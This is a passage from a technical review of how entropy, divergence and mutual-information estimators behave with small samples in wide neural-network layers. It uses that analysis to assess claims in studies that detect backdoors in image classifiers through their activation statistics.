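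No other estimator can fully solve the problem. An estimator is consistent if its error disappears as N and K grow, and Paninski also proved that no estimator of the entropy is consistent if N grows no faster than K raised to some power below 1. Paninski (2004) later proved, in *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, that a consistent estimator does exist when the number of samples per cell stays below one, or even falls towards zero slowly enough. Neither theorem gives a cutoff for a particular grid, but the five-dimensional example has only one sample for every 62,500 cells.

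When the shortage of samples is less extreme, the choice of estimator matters. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 estimators on randomly generated distributions with 256 to 262,144 cells. With 4,096 cells, the plug-in estimate needed 4,096 samples to stabilise, Miller-Madow needed 2,048, and Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost each needed 1,024. An estimate counted as stable if larger samples changed its mean squared error by less than 0.1, so a stable estimate can still be wrong.

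The Chao-Shen estimator uses the number of samples that are alone in their cells to estimate how much of the distribution the data do not cover. If every sample is alone, as in the five-dimensional grid, the estimated coverage is zero and the method has no basis for extrapolation.

### Kernel density estimates

A kernel estimate places a small bump, usually a normal density, on each sample instead of dividing the space into cells, and averages the bumps to obtain a density f̂. The entropy estimate is the average of −ln f̂ over the samples. It depends on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. Narrow bumps make the density too spiky, and wide ones blur it.

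The method assumes that the true density changes little over one bandwidth. The errors from small violations add up across dimensions. Blurring a standard normal distribution with a bandwidth of 0.5 raises its variance from 1 to 1.25 and its entropy by 0.11 nats per dimension. The total increase in entropy is 0.56 nats in five dimensions and 57 nats in 512 dimensions.

But a narrow bandwidth leaves the bumps isolated. For example, if 5,000 samples are drawn from 512 independent standard normal variables, two samples are typically 32 units apart, which is 64 times a bandwidth of 0.5. The estimated density at each sample then comes almost entirely from its own bump, and the entropy estimate is 124 nats, far below the true value of 726. Leaving out each sample's own bump, a common precaution, raises the estimate to about 1,800 nats.

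### Nearest-neighbour distances

Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed an estimator in 1987 that adapts the bandwidth to the data. It works as follows:

1. For each sample, find the distance ρ to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Compute the volume of the ball with that radius, V_d ρ^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
3. Since the ball contains k of the other N−1 samples, estimate the density at its centre as roughly k/[(N−1)V_d ρ^d].
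4. Average the negative logarithm of these densities, with a small correction that replaces k by e^ψ(k), where ψ is the digamma function.

The result is

ĥ = average of ln[(N−1) V_d ρ^d / e^ψ(k)].

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that k is easier to choose than a kernel's bandwidth.

The method assumes that the density is nearly constant within each ball. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016) proved in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* that in up to three dimensions, under certain conditions, the estimator is as accurate in large samples as if the density were known. In four or more dimensions, the bias usually prevents this. The leading term of the bias shrinks in proportion to (k/N)^(2/d), so halving it takes 2^(d/2) times as many samples. This factor is 5.7 in five dimensions, 1,024 in twenty,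 and about 10⁷⁷ in 512.

This happens because even nearest neighbours are far apart in high dimensions. In the example with 5,000 samples and 512 normal variables, a sample's nearest neighbour is only about 10% closer than an average sample, so the ball around the sample covers regions with very different densities.

Berrett and colleagues cancel the main bias terms by taking a weighted average of the estimates for several values of k. This restores full accuracy in any number of dimensions, but only if the density is smooth enough. In 512 dimensions, their theorem requires a smoothness of more than 256 derivatives. *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* (2016) similarly removes bias with Richardson extrapolation, which combines estimates so that their leading errors cancel.

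Lombardi and Pant (2015), in *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*, list near-exact relationships between variables and very unequal variances as problems besides high dimension. Both are likely in a trained network. The ReLU function adds another problem because it sets many activations to exactly zero. If two samples have identical activations, the distance between them is zero and its logarithm is −∞. This reflects a problem with the quantity being estimated, since a variable with a positive probability of being exactly zero has no density, and its differential entropy isn't defined in the usual sense.

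For one neuron, spacing estimators are a simpler relative of nearest-neighbour estimators and often work better. They sort the values and use the gaps between them, which are small where the density is high. *Estimation of Shannon differential entropy* (Madukaife and Ho, 2024) compared 27 estimators on samples of 10 to 100 points. Spacing estimators generally did best in one dimension. Nearest-neighbour estimators were generally the least accurate, but unlike spacing estimators, they also worked in the tests with two to five dimensions.

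*Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing* (Ho, Park and Oh, 2025) extends the spacing method to several dimensions by cutting each axis into segments and applying the method within each resulting cell. The paper reports better accuracy than nearest-neighbour estimators and good scaling in 10 to 40 dimensions. However, its proof of consistency requires far fewer cells than samples, and even two segments per axis make about 1.1 trillion cells in 40 dimensions. The theorem therefore does not explain good results in 40 dimensions, which may depend on the distributions tested.

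### The Gaussian formula

If the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, their entropy is

h = ½ ln[(2πe)^d det Σ].

An experimenter only needs to estimate the covariance Σ. If the data are not normal, the formula with the true covariance gives an upper bound on the entropy, as it does for a single neuron. It can also miss a change completely, such as when one normal cluster splits into two but the overall covariance stays the same.

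The formula fails when there are too few samples. For example, 500 samples from a layer of 512 neurons vary in at most 499 independent directions once their mean is subtracted, so they have no spread in at least 13 directions. The sample covariance matrix is therefore singular, its determinant is zero, and the estimated entropy is −∞, whatever the true value.

A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, but the estimate then depends on that constant. If the constant is small compared with the real variances, making it ten times larger adds about 15 nats from the 13 zero-variance directions alone.

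More samples than neurons make the determinant positive but still too small. For normally distributed data, the average error has an exact formula, which gives these values for 512 neurons:

| Samples | Bias of the Gaussian entropy, in nats |
|---|---|
| 500 | −∞ |
| 1,000 | −81.2 |
| 5,000 | −13.6 |
| 9,000 | −7.4 |
| 50,000 | −1.3 |

Suppose a test set contains 9,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images with identical distributions of activations. The triggered images would appear to have 74 nats less entropy. This apparent drop is larger than the true drop of 53.9 nats in the earlier example, where a layer's activations became 10% narrower. Subtracting the known bias corrects this when the data are normally distributed, but only approximately for real activations.

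*Time-series Random Process Complexity Ranking Using a Bound on Conditional Differential Entropy* (2025) reports the same tendency in practice. An entropy bound computed from 200 test points was consistently too low, and the error grew with the dimension.

### Copula models

Copula methods estimate joint entropy by subtracting the dependence between coordinates from the sum of their separate entropies. They need kernel estimates only in one and two dimensions, where these work well. The software of Tagasovska and colleagues estimates the density of each coordinate with a normal kernel. For each pair of coordinates, it first transforms the values to a standard normal scale, because an ordinary kernel would extend past the edges of the square on which a copula is defined.

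This estimator is weak when there are many pairs, because bias in the pairwise estimates adds up. If the estimated dependence of each pair is 0.001 nats too high, the joint entropy estimate for five coordinates, which form 10 pairs, is 0.01 nats too low. For 512 coordinates, which form 130,816 pairs, it is about 131 nats too low. Truncating the vine avoids this accumulation but leaves out some of the dependence.

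### Distances between two samples

Divergences pose a further problem because the estimate depends on how two samples overlap. If a histogram cell contains even one triggered image but no clean images, the histogram estimate of D(triggered‖clean) is infinite, often only because the clean sample was too small to include an image in that cell.

The usual fix gives each empty cell a small probability ε, but the choice of ε can determine the result. If 10% of triggered images fall in an empty cell, that cell contributes 0.1 ln(0.1/ε) to the divergence. This is 0.69 nats for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1.61 nats for ε = 10⁻⁸.

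JS divergence and TV distance stay finite, but they are no more informative on a sparse grid. Two samples of 5,000 from the same uniform distribution over 312.5 million cells would usually have no cell in common. The estimated TV distance would then be 1 and the estimated JS divergence ln 2, the same values as for distributions that do not overlap.

Even on a well-filled histogram, two samples from one distribution never match exactly, so the estimated distance is positive. *Two-dimensional Parallel Tempering for Constrained Optimization* (2025) derives the average KL divergence between a histogram of N samples and its own source as (K−1)/(2N). For histograms of two samples, with N and M members, the corresponding approximation is

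½(K−1)(1/N + 1/M).

The same derivation covers correlated samples, with a smaller effective sample size in place of N. This matters when an experimenter counts neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer as separate observations, because their values tend to be similar.

Nearest-neighbour estimates of KL divergence use distances between samples instead of cells. For each triggered sample, they compare the distance to its k-th nearest clean neighbour with the distance to its k-th nearest triggered neighbour. If the clean neighbours are much further away, the estimated divergence is large. These estimates can be too low, the opposite of the error histograms make. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) tested them on a set of binary images and found them reliable in 6 to 15 dimensions, but increasingly too low in higher dimensions.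 *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) states that such estimators generally need a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Few triggered images and unequal groups

An experimenter who has the trigger can stamp it on every available image, so the triggered and clean groups can be equally large. A defender who has only the poisoned training set may have just 500 triggered images among 50,000, as in CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

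The smaller group then dominates the error. The next table shows the average estimated distance between two samples from the *same* uniform distribution over 50 bins, where the clean sample always has 5,000 members:

| Triggered samples | KL, in nats | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

With 50 triggered images, chance alone produces a KL divergence as large as the per-neuron values Li and colleagues measured in backdoored networks. The TV distance produced by chance falls more slowly than the KL divergence as the sample grows, roughly as the inverse square root of the sample size.

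Collecting more clean images does little to improve the estimate when triggered images are scarce. *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (Stein and de Frutos, 2026) derives an error bound for its estimator that is proportional to 1/√N + 1/√M, where N and M are the sizes of the two samples. With 500 triggered images, increasing the clean sample from 5,000 to 49,500 lowers this bound by only 16%.

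For entropy differences, a simple precaution is to draw random clean subsets of the same size as the triggered group and average their entropy estimates. If the clean and triggered distributions have a similar shape, the two estimates then have similar biases, which mostly cancel in the difference. However, both estimates have the larger bias of a small sample, so neither is accurate by itself.

Small samples are less harmful when a method estimates only a few numbers, as BNP does when it prunes with ten clean images.

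### Remedies and their costs

Reducing the number of dimensions before estimation is often the best option. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it when the dimension is large relative to the sample size, but gives no fixed cutoff. However, the divergence can be smaller in the reduced data than in the original data. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions with the most variance, so it may discard a direction that contains the trigger's effect.

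Choosing the direction that best separates the two groups can overstate the distance between them. With 500 samples in 512 dimensions, some direction almost always separates any 250 of them perfectly from the other 250, even if the labels are random. The experimenter therefore has to choose the direction on one set of images and measure the distance on another.

An alternative is to average over many random one-dimensional projections. For each projected triggered value, Stein and de Frutos count how many of K randomly drawn clean values lie below it. If the clean and triggered distributions are the same, every count from 0 to K is equally likely, so the divergence of the counts from a uniform distribution measures how much the two distributions differ. They proved that the exact version of this quantity never exceeds the full divergence. Their estimator was more stable than a neural one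 in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, but that test used independent coordinates and summed their separate divergences, so it provides little evidence about random projections.

Random projections can also greatly reduce the measured effect of a trigger. Suppose a trigger shifts one of 512 independent standard normal activations by 6 standard deviations. The full KL divergence is 18 nats, but the divergence along a single random direction averages only 18/512 ≈ 0.035 nats.

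A permutation test accounts for the positive distance that can arise by chance. The experimenter pools the two groups, shuffles the "clean" and "triggered" labels while keeping the group sizes, and recomputes the distance, say, 999 times. If the original distance exceeds all the shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.001. Empty cells and unequal groups affect the shuffled distances too, so the test remains valid even with a biased estimator. When the same images appear with and without the trigger, the shuffling must swap labels only within each pair.

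The test requires a thousand computations instead of one. It can show that a difference exists, but not how large it is or whether a backdoor caused it.

Bootstrap intervals describe variation between samples. The method draws N samples with replacement from the original N, recomputes the estimate many times and reports the range that contains, say, 95% of the results. Bootstrapping does not remove bias and can add some. In the five-dimensional grid, with all 5,000 samples in separate cells, resampling lowers the estimate from 8.52 to about 7.94 nats. The 95% interval, roughly 7.93 to 7.96, excludes the original estimate and is more than 11 nats below the true value of 19.6.

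The bootstrap is even less reliable for nearest-neighbour estimates, because about 63% of the points in a bootstrap sample have a duplicate, which makes their nearest-neighbour distance zero. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids these duplicates, but the resulting confidence interval reflects the smaller sample size and must be rescaled.

Reporting the estimate at several sample sizes takes little extra work and often reveals bias. In the grid example, samples of 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 would give 7.1, 7.8 and 8.5 nats, a steady rise that shows the estimate has not converged. A flat curve is weaker evidence of convergence. For the nearest-neighbour estimator in 512 dimensions, doubling the sample reduces the leading bias term by only 0.27%, so the curve can look flat while the bias remains large. In that case, a more informative check is to draw normal vectors with the same dimension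 and sample size as the activations, apply the estimator, and compare the result with the entropy given by the exact formula.

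## Estimating mutual information from finite samples

Mutual information is a difference of entropies, so histogram and nearest-neighbour estimates of it have the same errors in wide layers as estimates of entropy. In an ordinary network, the exact mutual information between the images of a data set and a layer's activations is also usually a constant, whatever the network has learned. Adding noise to the network makes this quantity meaningful, but its value depends on the amount of noise. Neural estimators can then measure a few nats in hundreds of dimensions if the data have a simple structure, but they can give different values for two groups of images just because one group is larger.

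### Deterministic networks

An ordinary trained network always computes the same activations T from the same image X. Suppose that a data set has n distinct, equally likely images and that a layer gives each one a different vector. Without T, the uncertainty about the image is H(X) = ln n. The vector T identifies the image exactly, so H(X|T) = 0 and

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = ln n.

For the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, this is 8.52 nats before and after training, with or without a backdoor. The distances between the vectors don't affect it, because two vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place still count as different.

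Goldfeld and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if the non-linearity is strictly monotone, like tanh, almost any choice of weights gives different images different vectors. ReLU is not strictly monotone, but two images would get the same vector only if they matched in every active neuron, which is unlikely in a wide layer. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, I(X;T) is typically infinite.

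### What binning measures

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that I(X;T) falls during training, and Saxe and colleagues (2018) studied the same effect. Both groups divided each neuron's output range into bins and measured the mutual information between the image and the binned activations. In a deterministic network, this equals the entropy of the binned activations.

For a single tanh neuron, the binned value can fall while the true one stays the same. Suppose the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely and the bins have width 0.1. With a weight of 0.3, the outputs are 0.29, 0.54, 0.72 and 0.83. They fall into four different bins, which gives ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If training raises the weight to 2, all four outputs lie between 0.96 and 1, so they share one bin and the binned information is zero. The true value is 1.386 nats in both cases, since the outputs still differ. With bins of width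 0.01, the binned information at a weight of 2 would be 0.562 nats.

Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement on the network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, which had 4,096 possible inputs. As they made the bins smaller, the curves approached a flat line at ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats. They conclude that the binned entropy measures how tightly the activations cluster. The clustering is real, but how much of it appears depends on the bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* found more compression in the same ReLU network when the bins followed the distribution of the activations than when they were fixed. The paper says that fixed bins underestimate compression, but neither binning method estimates I(X;T) in a deterministic network.

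Binning also fails in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in a convolutional network for MNIST, but the entropy stayed close to ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training. So nearly every image had its own combination of bins, as in the state counts of Bajcsy and colleagues.

### Adding noise to the network

The remedy of Goldfeld and colleagues is to add random noise to every hidden neuron:

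T = f(previous layer) + Z,

where Z is normally distributed with standard deviation β. I(X;T) can then fall as the activations cluster. The network has to train and operate with this noise. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* contrasts this with earlier work that added noise only for the measurement, where the network itself never lost any information.

The value now depends on β. A neuron whose signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 carries ½ ln(1 + 1/β²) nats, which is 0.99 at β = 0.4, 1.63 at 0.2 and 4.61 at 0.01. This explains why all of Liu and colleagues' values rose when they halved their noise from 0.4 to 0.2.

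Doubling the signal has the same effect as halving the noise. A trigger that only made activations larger would therefore raise I(X;T), even if the layer still distinguished the same kinds of image. The non-linearity matters for a similar reason, since tanh limits activations to between −1 and 1, while ReLU sets no upper limit. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's small network with added noise, information fell clearly with tanh at β = 0.005 but hardly at all with ReLU.

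The effect of noise also depends on the layer's width. Small differences add up across neurons, as they do in the distance between clean and triggered activations, so noise that hides which image produced a single neuron's activation may hide almost nothing in a layer of 512 neurons.

Stronger noise would hide more, but it also changes the network. The MNIST network made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. These noise levels do not transfer directly to the ResNet-18 of Liu and colleagues, which kept its accuracy above 90% at 0.4. But good accuracy does not show that a noisy network represents a trigger as an ordinary one would, so comparing the two networks' activations would be a useful check.

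Goldfeld and colleagues also built an estimator for noisy networks. It places a normal distribution of width β on each activation vector, taken before the noise is added, and computes the entropy of the resulting mixture. The mixture has the form of a kernel density estimate whose bandwidth is the network's actual noise level rather than an arbitrary choice. The estimator then subtracts the average entropy of T for a single image, which it obtains by passing the image through the network many times.

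The error bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, but grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For a small network whose hidden layers had at most ten neurons, the bound required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, although 4 million were enough in practice. A layer of 512 neurons would require far too many samples, so studies of large networks use trained estimators instead.

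### MINE and InfoNCE

MINE (mutual information neural estimation) and InfoNCE both train an auxiliary network, the critic, which assigns a score f(x,t) to an image x and an activation vector t. In a true pair, t comes from x, while in a shuffled pair it comes from a randomly chosen image. The better the critic distinguishes true pairs from shuffled ones, the more information T must carry about X.

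Let P be the distribution of true pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs, so that I(X;T) = D(P‖Q). Weight Q by e^f and rescale it to obtain a new distribution Q_f. Then

D(P‖Q) − D(P‖Q_f) = E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f],

where E_P and E_Q are averages over true and shuffled pairs. KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side cannot exceed I(X;T). It is equal to I(X;T) when f is the logarithm of p/q, up to a constant. MINE adjusts the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

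InfoNCE turns the task into a multiple-choice test. For each image xᵢ, the critic scores K candidate vectors, one of which is the true tᵢ. The estimate is the average over images of

ln [ e^f(xᵢ,tᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,tⱼ) ) ] = ln K + ln sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the true vector's share of the total Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,tⱼ). A share cannot exceed 1, so ln sᵢ is at most zero and the estimate is at most ln K. A critic that guesses at random has sᵢ = 1/K and an estimate of zero. One that always gives the true vector half of the total reaches ln K − 0.69.

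Liu and colleagues used 512 wrong candidates to estimate I(X;T), which caps the estimate at 6.24 nats. For a class whose 5,000 images all stay distinguishable, this ceiling is 2.28 nats below the true value. They used 256 wrong candidates for I(T;Y_pred), which lowers the ceiling to 5.55 nats.

Liu and colleagues chose InfoNCE over MINE because its estimates were steadier and more accurate in a test on normal variables with three and five dimensions. Only three dimensions carried information, and if the stated noise level of 0.5 is a variance, the true mutual information was 1.5 ln 7 = 2.92 nats. The test is a reasonable comparison of the two methods, but it provides little evidence of their accuracy on images and 512 activations.

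### Rare matches and the logarithm of the sample size

MINE has no ceiling at ln K, but it becomes unstable. Suppose again that all 5,000 images are distinguishable. With the ideal critic, e^f is 5,000 when a shuffled pair matches and zero otherwise. The average over all shuffled pairs is 1, because one in 5,000 matches. But a batch of 512 shuffled pairs contains no match about 90% of the time. The batch average is then zero, and the estimate is infinite. A trained critic gives finite scores, so in practice the estimate is too high in most batches and drops sharply when a batch contains a match.

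Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this variance grows exponentially with the information. For NWJ, a close relative of MINE that uses E_P[f] − E_Q[e^(f−1)], the variance with an ideal critic and n shuffled pairs is at least

(e^I − 1)/n.

For MINE, the same bound holds in the limit of large n. The table shows the minimum number of shuffled pairs NWJ needs for a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, and the number of candidates InfoNCE needs for its ceiling to reach the true value.

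| True information, nats | Shuffled pairs for NWJ | Candidates for InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | 8 |
| 4 | 5,360 | 55 |
| 6 | 40,200 | 404 |
| 8.52 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits e^f to a fixed range before averaging. This reduces the variance, but the estimate may exceed the true mutual information.

A more careful algorithm cannot remove the difficulty entirely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. It proves that when N is at least 50, the bound is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. With 5,000 samples, the limit is 22.0 nats.

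Their argument for KL divergence starts with a method that is given p and N samples from q. They then replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence of p from this mixture is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, N draws from the mixture all come from q, and the method cannot distinguish them from samples of q itself. A method that is reliable for the mixture therefore cannot report more than ln N for q either.

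The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, so a larger estimate may still be correct. How much this limit matters depends on what X represents. If X is one of 5,000 particular images, I(X;T) cannot exceed 8.52 nats anyway. If X is any image of that kind, the true value could be much larger. At β = 0.4, 512 neurons with independent normal signals would carry 507 nats. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method could certify more than a small part of that from 5,000 images.

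### Comparing 5,000 clean images with 500 triggered ones

At a poisoning rate of 1%, CIFAR-10 has 500 triggered training images in total and nearly 5,000 clean ones in each class. If the network treats both groups alike and keeps every image distinguishable, the exact mutual information is ln 5,000 = 8.52 nats for 5,000 clean images and ln 500 = 6.21 nats for the triggered ones. The difference of 2.30 nats comes entirely from the number of images.

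InfoNCE reduces this gap but does not remove it. If the 512 wrong candidates are drawn at random with replacement, those drawn from the 500 triggered images will often include a copy of the right one, and the critic gives both copies the same score. This limits the average estimate to about 5.66 nats for the triggered group and 6.17 nats for the clean group.

The critic also learns less from fewer examples. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of one-dimensional variables. InfoNCE had an average error of 1.82 with 500 samples and 1.07 with 5,000, using a critic of width 128, the width Liu and colleagues used. Images are likely to need more samples than one-dimensional variables.

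The direction of the error depends on when training stops. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that the estimate on the critic's own training samples kept rising past the true value, while the estimate on held-out samples rose and then collapsed. They stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point. Liu and colleagues stopped when improvement fell below a threshold. If they measured improvement on the training samples, this rule is unreliable, because the training estimate shows no visible change as it passes the true value.

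Matched subsamples, the precaution described earlier for entropy differences, remove most of the effect of size:

1. Draw 500 clean images, 50 from each class if the triggered images came equally from all ten.
2. Train a new critic on them with the same architecture, number of candidates and stopping rule as for the triggered group.
3. Repeat this with other clean subsets.
4. Compare the triggered estimate with the range of clean estimates.

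The 49,500 clean images of the poisoned training set can be split into 99 such non-overlapping subsets. If the trigger made no difference, the triggered estimate would be the lowest of the 100 about 1% of the time. This comparison requires training 100 critics for each epoch. The errors may still differ if one group forms a tight cluster and the other does not.

Liu and colleagues made the mixed target-class sample the same size as the samples from the other classes, but they also treated the triggered images as a separate group and used all of them, without matching that group's size. This weakens their comparison of poisoning rates, including the collapse of WaNet's I(X;T) at 1%, because the number of triggered images fell from 5,000 to 500 along with the rate. Differences between attacks at the same rate are more trustworthy, because every attack at 1% had 500 triggered images.

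Abdelaleem and colleagues also measure and partly correct the effect of sample size. They split the data into two, three or more equal parts, estimate the mutual information in each part, and extrapolate the trend to an infinite sample. If the trend is not a straight line, they report that the estimate has failed. The scatter between the parts provides an error bar.

### Recent benchmarks

Foresti and colleagues compared several kinds of estimator and found that none was best overall. For their tests with real images, they paired the images so that the true mutual information was known. In the label tests, the two images in a pair shared only their class, so their mutual information was at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The table shows the errors in nats at the highest true value tested. KSG is a nearest-neighbour method, and MINDE-C uses a diffusion model.

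| Data | Dimensions | True value | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE-C | KSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 features, labels | 16 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 features, labels | 512 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | unstable | too slow |
| MNIST pixels, labels | 784 | 2.3 | too slow | 0.40 | 0.51 | too slow |
| MNIST pixels, brightness | 784 | 5 | too slow | 2.30 | 0.93 | too slow |

The result for 512 features is encouraging because the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 is the same size. But those features came from a trained network that had already separated the classes, and the critic only had to recognise the class. Within a single class, I(X;T) depends on differences between individual images, which are probably much harder to learn.

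The number of samples needed to estimate mutual information seems to depend more on how simple the data's structure is than on how many dimensions it has. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits (2.77 nats) of information. When ten underlying variables carried this information, their method recovered it from only 256 samples. When 100 or 500 variables carried it, about 100,000 samples were not enough. For pairs of noisy MNIST images that shared only their digit, the estimate from 16,384 samples was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3 bits.

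Mutual information remains difficult to estimate when its true value is large. For an older test on normally distributed data, *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) reports a mean squared error of about 0.12 for both InfoNCE and MINE at 2 bits, but 18.4 for InfoNCE and 1.97 for MINE at 10 bits. *InfoBridge* (2025) tested estimators on data with 20 to 160 dimensions and true values from 10 to 80, using 100,000 training samples. MINE and InfoNCE failed to estimate the high values correctly, and the paper's own generative method came closest.

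Generative methods avoid the logarithmic ceiling but are sensitive to how the data are distributed. In a 64-dimensional test with 128 nats of true mutual information, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats for normally distributed variables. Its estimate fell to about 50 nats after each variable was transformed to have a uniform distribution, which left the true mutual information unchanged.

For backdoor research, the most relevant warning is that estimators can fail on raw pixels. Foresti and colleagues report that MINE and similar methods failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images but were nearly perfect on compressed ones. The critic network used by Liu and colleagues had to match images with activations, although it did detect the Blend trigger in the images almost perfectly. If an experimenter adds noise only at the measured layer, the critic can use the layer's activations before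 the noise as a compressed form of the image. The true mutual information stays the same because these activations contain everything from the image that can reach T.

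## What a rise in entropy says about input complexity

Even when estimated accurately, a rise in latent entropy does not by itself show that the inputs became more complex. Chacón and Najafirad took the 27% rise in their autoencoder's latent entropy as a sign that the backdoor "increases the data complexity of the input set". But stamping a fixed patch on every image of one class adds no entropy to the images, and about half of the reported rise occurred on images without the patch. The two main papers they cite for the claim don't support it either, since one measures something else and the other found nearly the opposite.

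### The complexity of a learning task

The argument behind the claim is that poisoned data give a network a more complex task, which forces it to memorise its training data and so to overfit. For the link between complexity and memorisation, Chacón and Najafirad cite Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, who wanted to predict how easily a network trained for one task can learn another. They define the complexity of a labelled data set D as

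C(D) = the minimum over all rules p of L(p) + K(p).

A rule p gives the probability of each label for a given image. L(p) is the sum of −ln p(label | image) over the data set, so it is large when the rule predicts badly. K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the rule, the length of the shortest program that computes it. A task is simple if a short program predicts the labels well.

This definition depends only on how hard it is to get from an image to its label, not on how varied the images are. As *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) points out, most of the information in a data set usually concerns details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the foliage of trees or objects in the background. More varied backgrounds could therefore greatly increase the entropy of the images while barely changing the complexity of the task.

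Random labels have the opposite effect. If the 60,000 MNIST training images stay the same but each receives a random label, no rule can predict the labels, and C(D) is about 60,000 × ln 10 ≈ 138,000 nats. Achille and colleagues call this a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task, because there is no pattern to learn.

A network can learn a typical backdoor as a short rule, without memorising individual images as it would for random labels. If the trigger is one bright pixel, the rule is "if this pixel is bright, answer with the target class". Specifying one of 784 pixels and one of ten classes takes ln 7,840 ≈ 9 nats, plus a constant for the "if".

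In the autoencoder experiment, the rectangular patch probably made the labels easier to predict. Every 0 had the patch and no other digit did, so the patch alone was enough to identify a 0. The autoencoder was also trained without labels, so this measure of complexity doesn't directly apply to it.

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable in general. For neural networks, Achille and colleagues replace K(p) with the information in the weights, which is the KL divergence between a distribution of weights after training and a reference distribution chosen beforehand. They distinguish this from the information in the activations. Higher latent entropy therefore does not measure task complexity, whether complexity is defined by K(p) or by the information in the weights.

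### Overfitting around a triggered image

The other paper tested whether backdoors rely on overfitting, as the developers of Neural Cleanse had suggested. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A new measure for overfitting and its implications for backdooring*, reasoned that an overfitted network has an irregular decision boundary, so small changes to an image should often change its predicted class. Their measure, W, works as follows:

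1. Add random Gaussian noise to an image several hundred times.
2. Record the predicted class of each noisy copy.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares of copies assigned to each class.

If all the copies receive the same class, W is zero. If 60%, 30% and 10% of them go to three different classes, W is 0.90 nats.

Grosse and colleagues expected W to be high around triggered images if backdoors relied on overfitting. They compared 25 test images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, with and without a working trigger. W was consistently low with the trigger, especially when the noise was strong. They conclude that backdoors underfit, meaning that other features of the image hardly matter once the trigger is present.

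The difference was large enough to detect in most of their tests. They trained three clean and nine backdoored networks and used statistical tests to compare W on images with and without a pattern. They scored each test by the area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of the data poisoned, the three tests scored 0.80, 0.89 and 0.99. On Fashion-MNIST with only 250 poisoned images, the weakest test scored 0.94. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 63% accurate on clean images, so those results may not carry over to well-trained networks.

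However, W can also be low without a planted backdoor. Neural Cleanse can search a clean network for a pattern that sends every image to one class. The tests flagged all the patterns it found as backdoors, including those from clean networks. Low entropy around an image seems to mean that some pattern dominates the prediction, whether or not an attacker planted it.

A claim about the model's complexity is easier to defend than one about the inputs' complexity. A later version of the paper by Grosse and colleagues cites Cinà and colleagues (2021), who found that a model that is too simple has to become more complex to learn a backdoor. This is plausible, since the model must learn an extra rule, but it does not imply that the triggered images are more complex or that their latent representations have higher entropy.

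### Why a fixed patch adds no entropy to the images

Let X be an image drawn at random from a data set, and let g be the operation that stamps a rectangle on every 0 and leaves the other digits alone. Writing the joint entropy of X and g(X) in two ways gives

H(X) + H(g(X)|X) = H(g(X)) + H(X|g(X)).

The original image completely determines the stamped one, so H(g(X)|X) = 0 and

H(g(X)) = H(X) − H(X|g(X)) ≤ H(X).

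Stamping the rectangle onto the images cannot raise their entropy, but it can lower it if the rectangle hides the only difference between two images. For 60,000 distinct and equally likely images, the entropy is ln 60,000 = 11.0 nats, and stamping doesn't change it as long as the images remain distinct.

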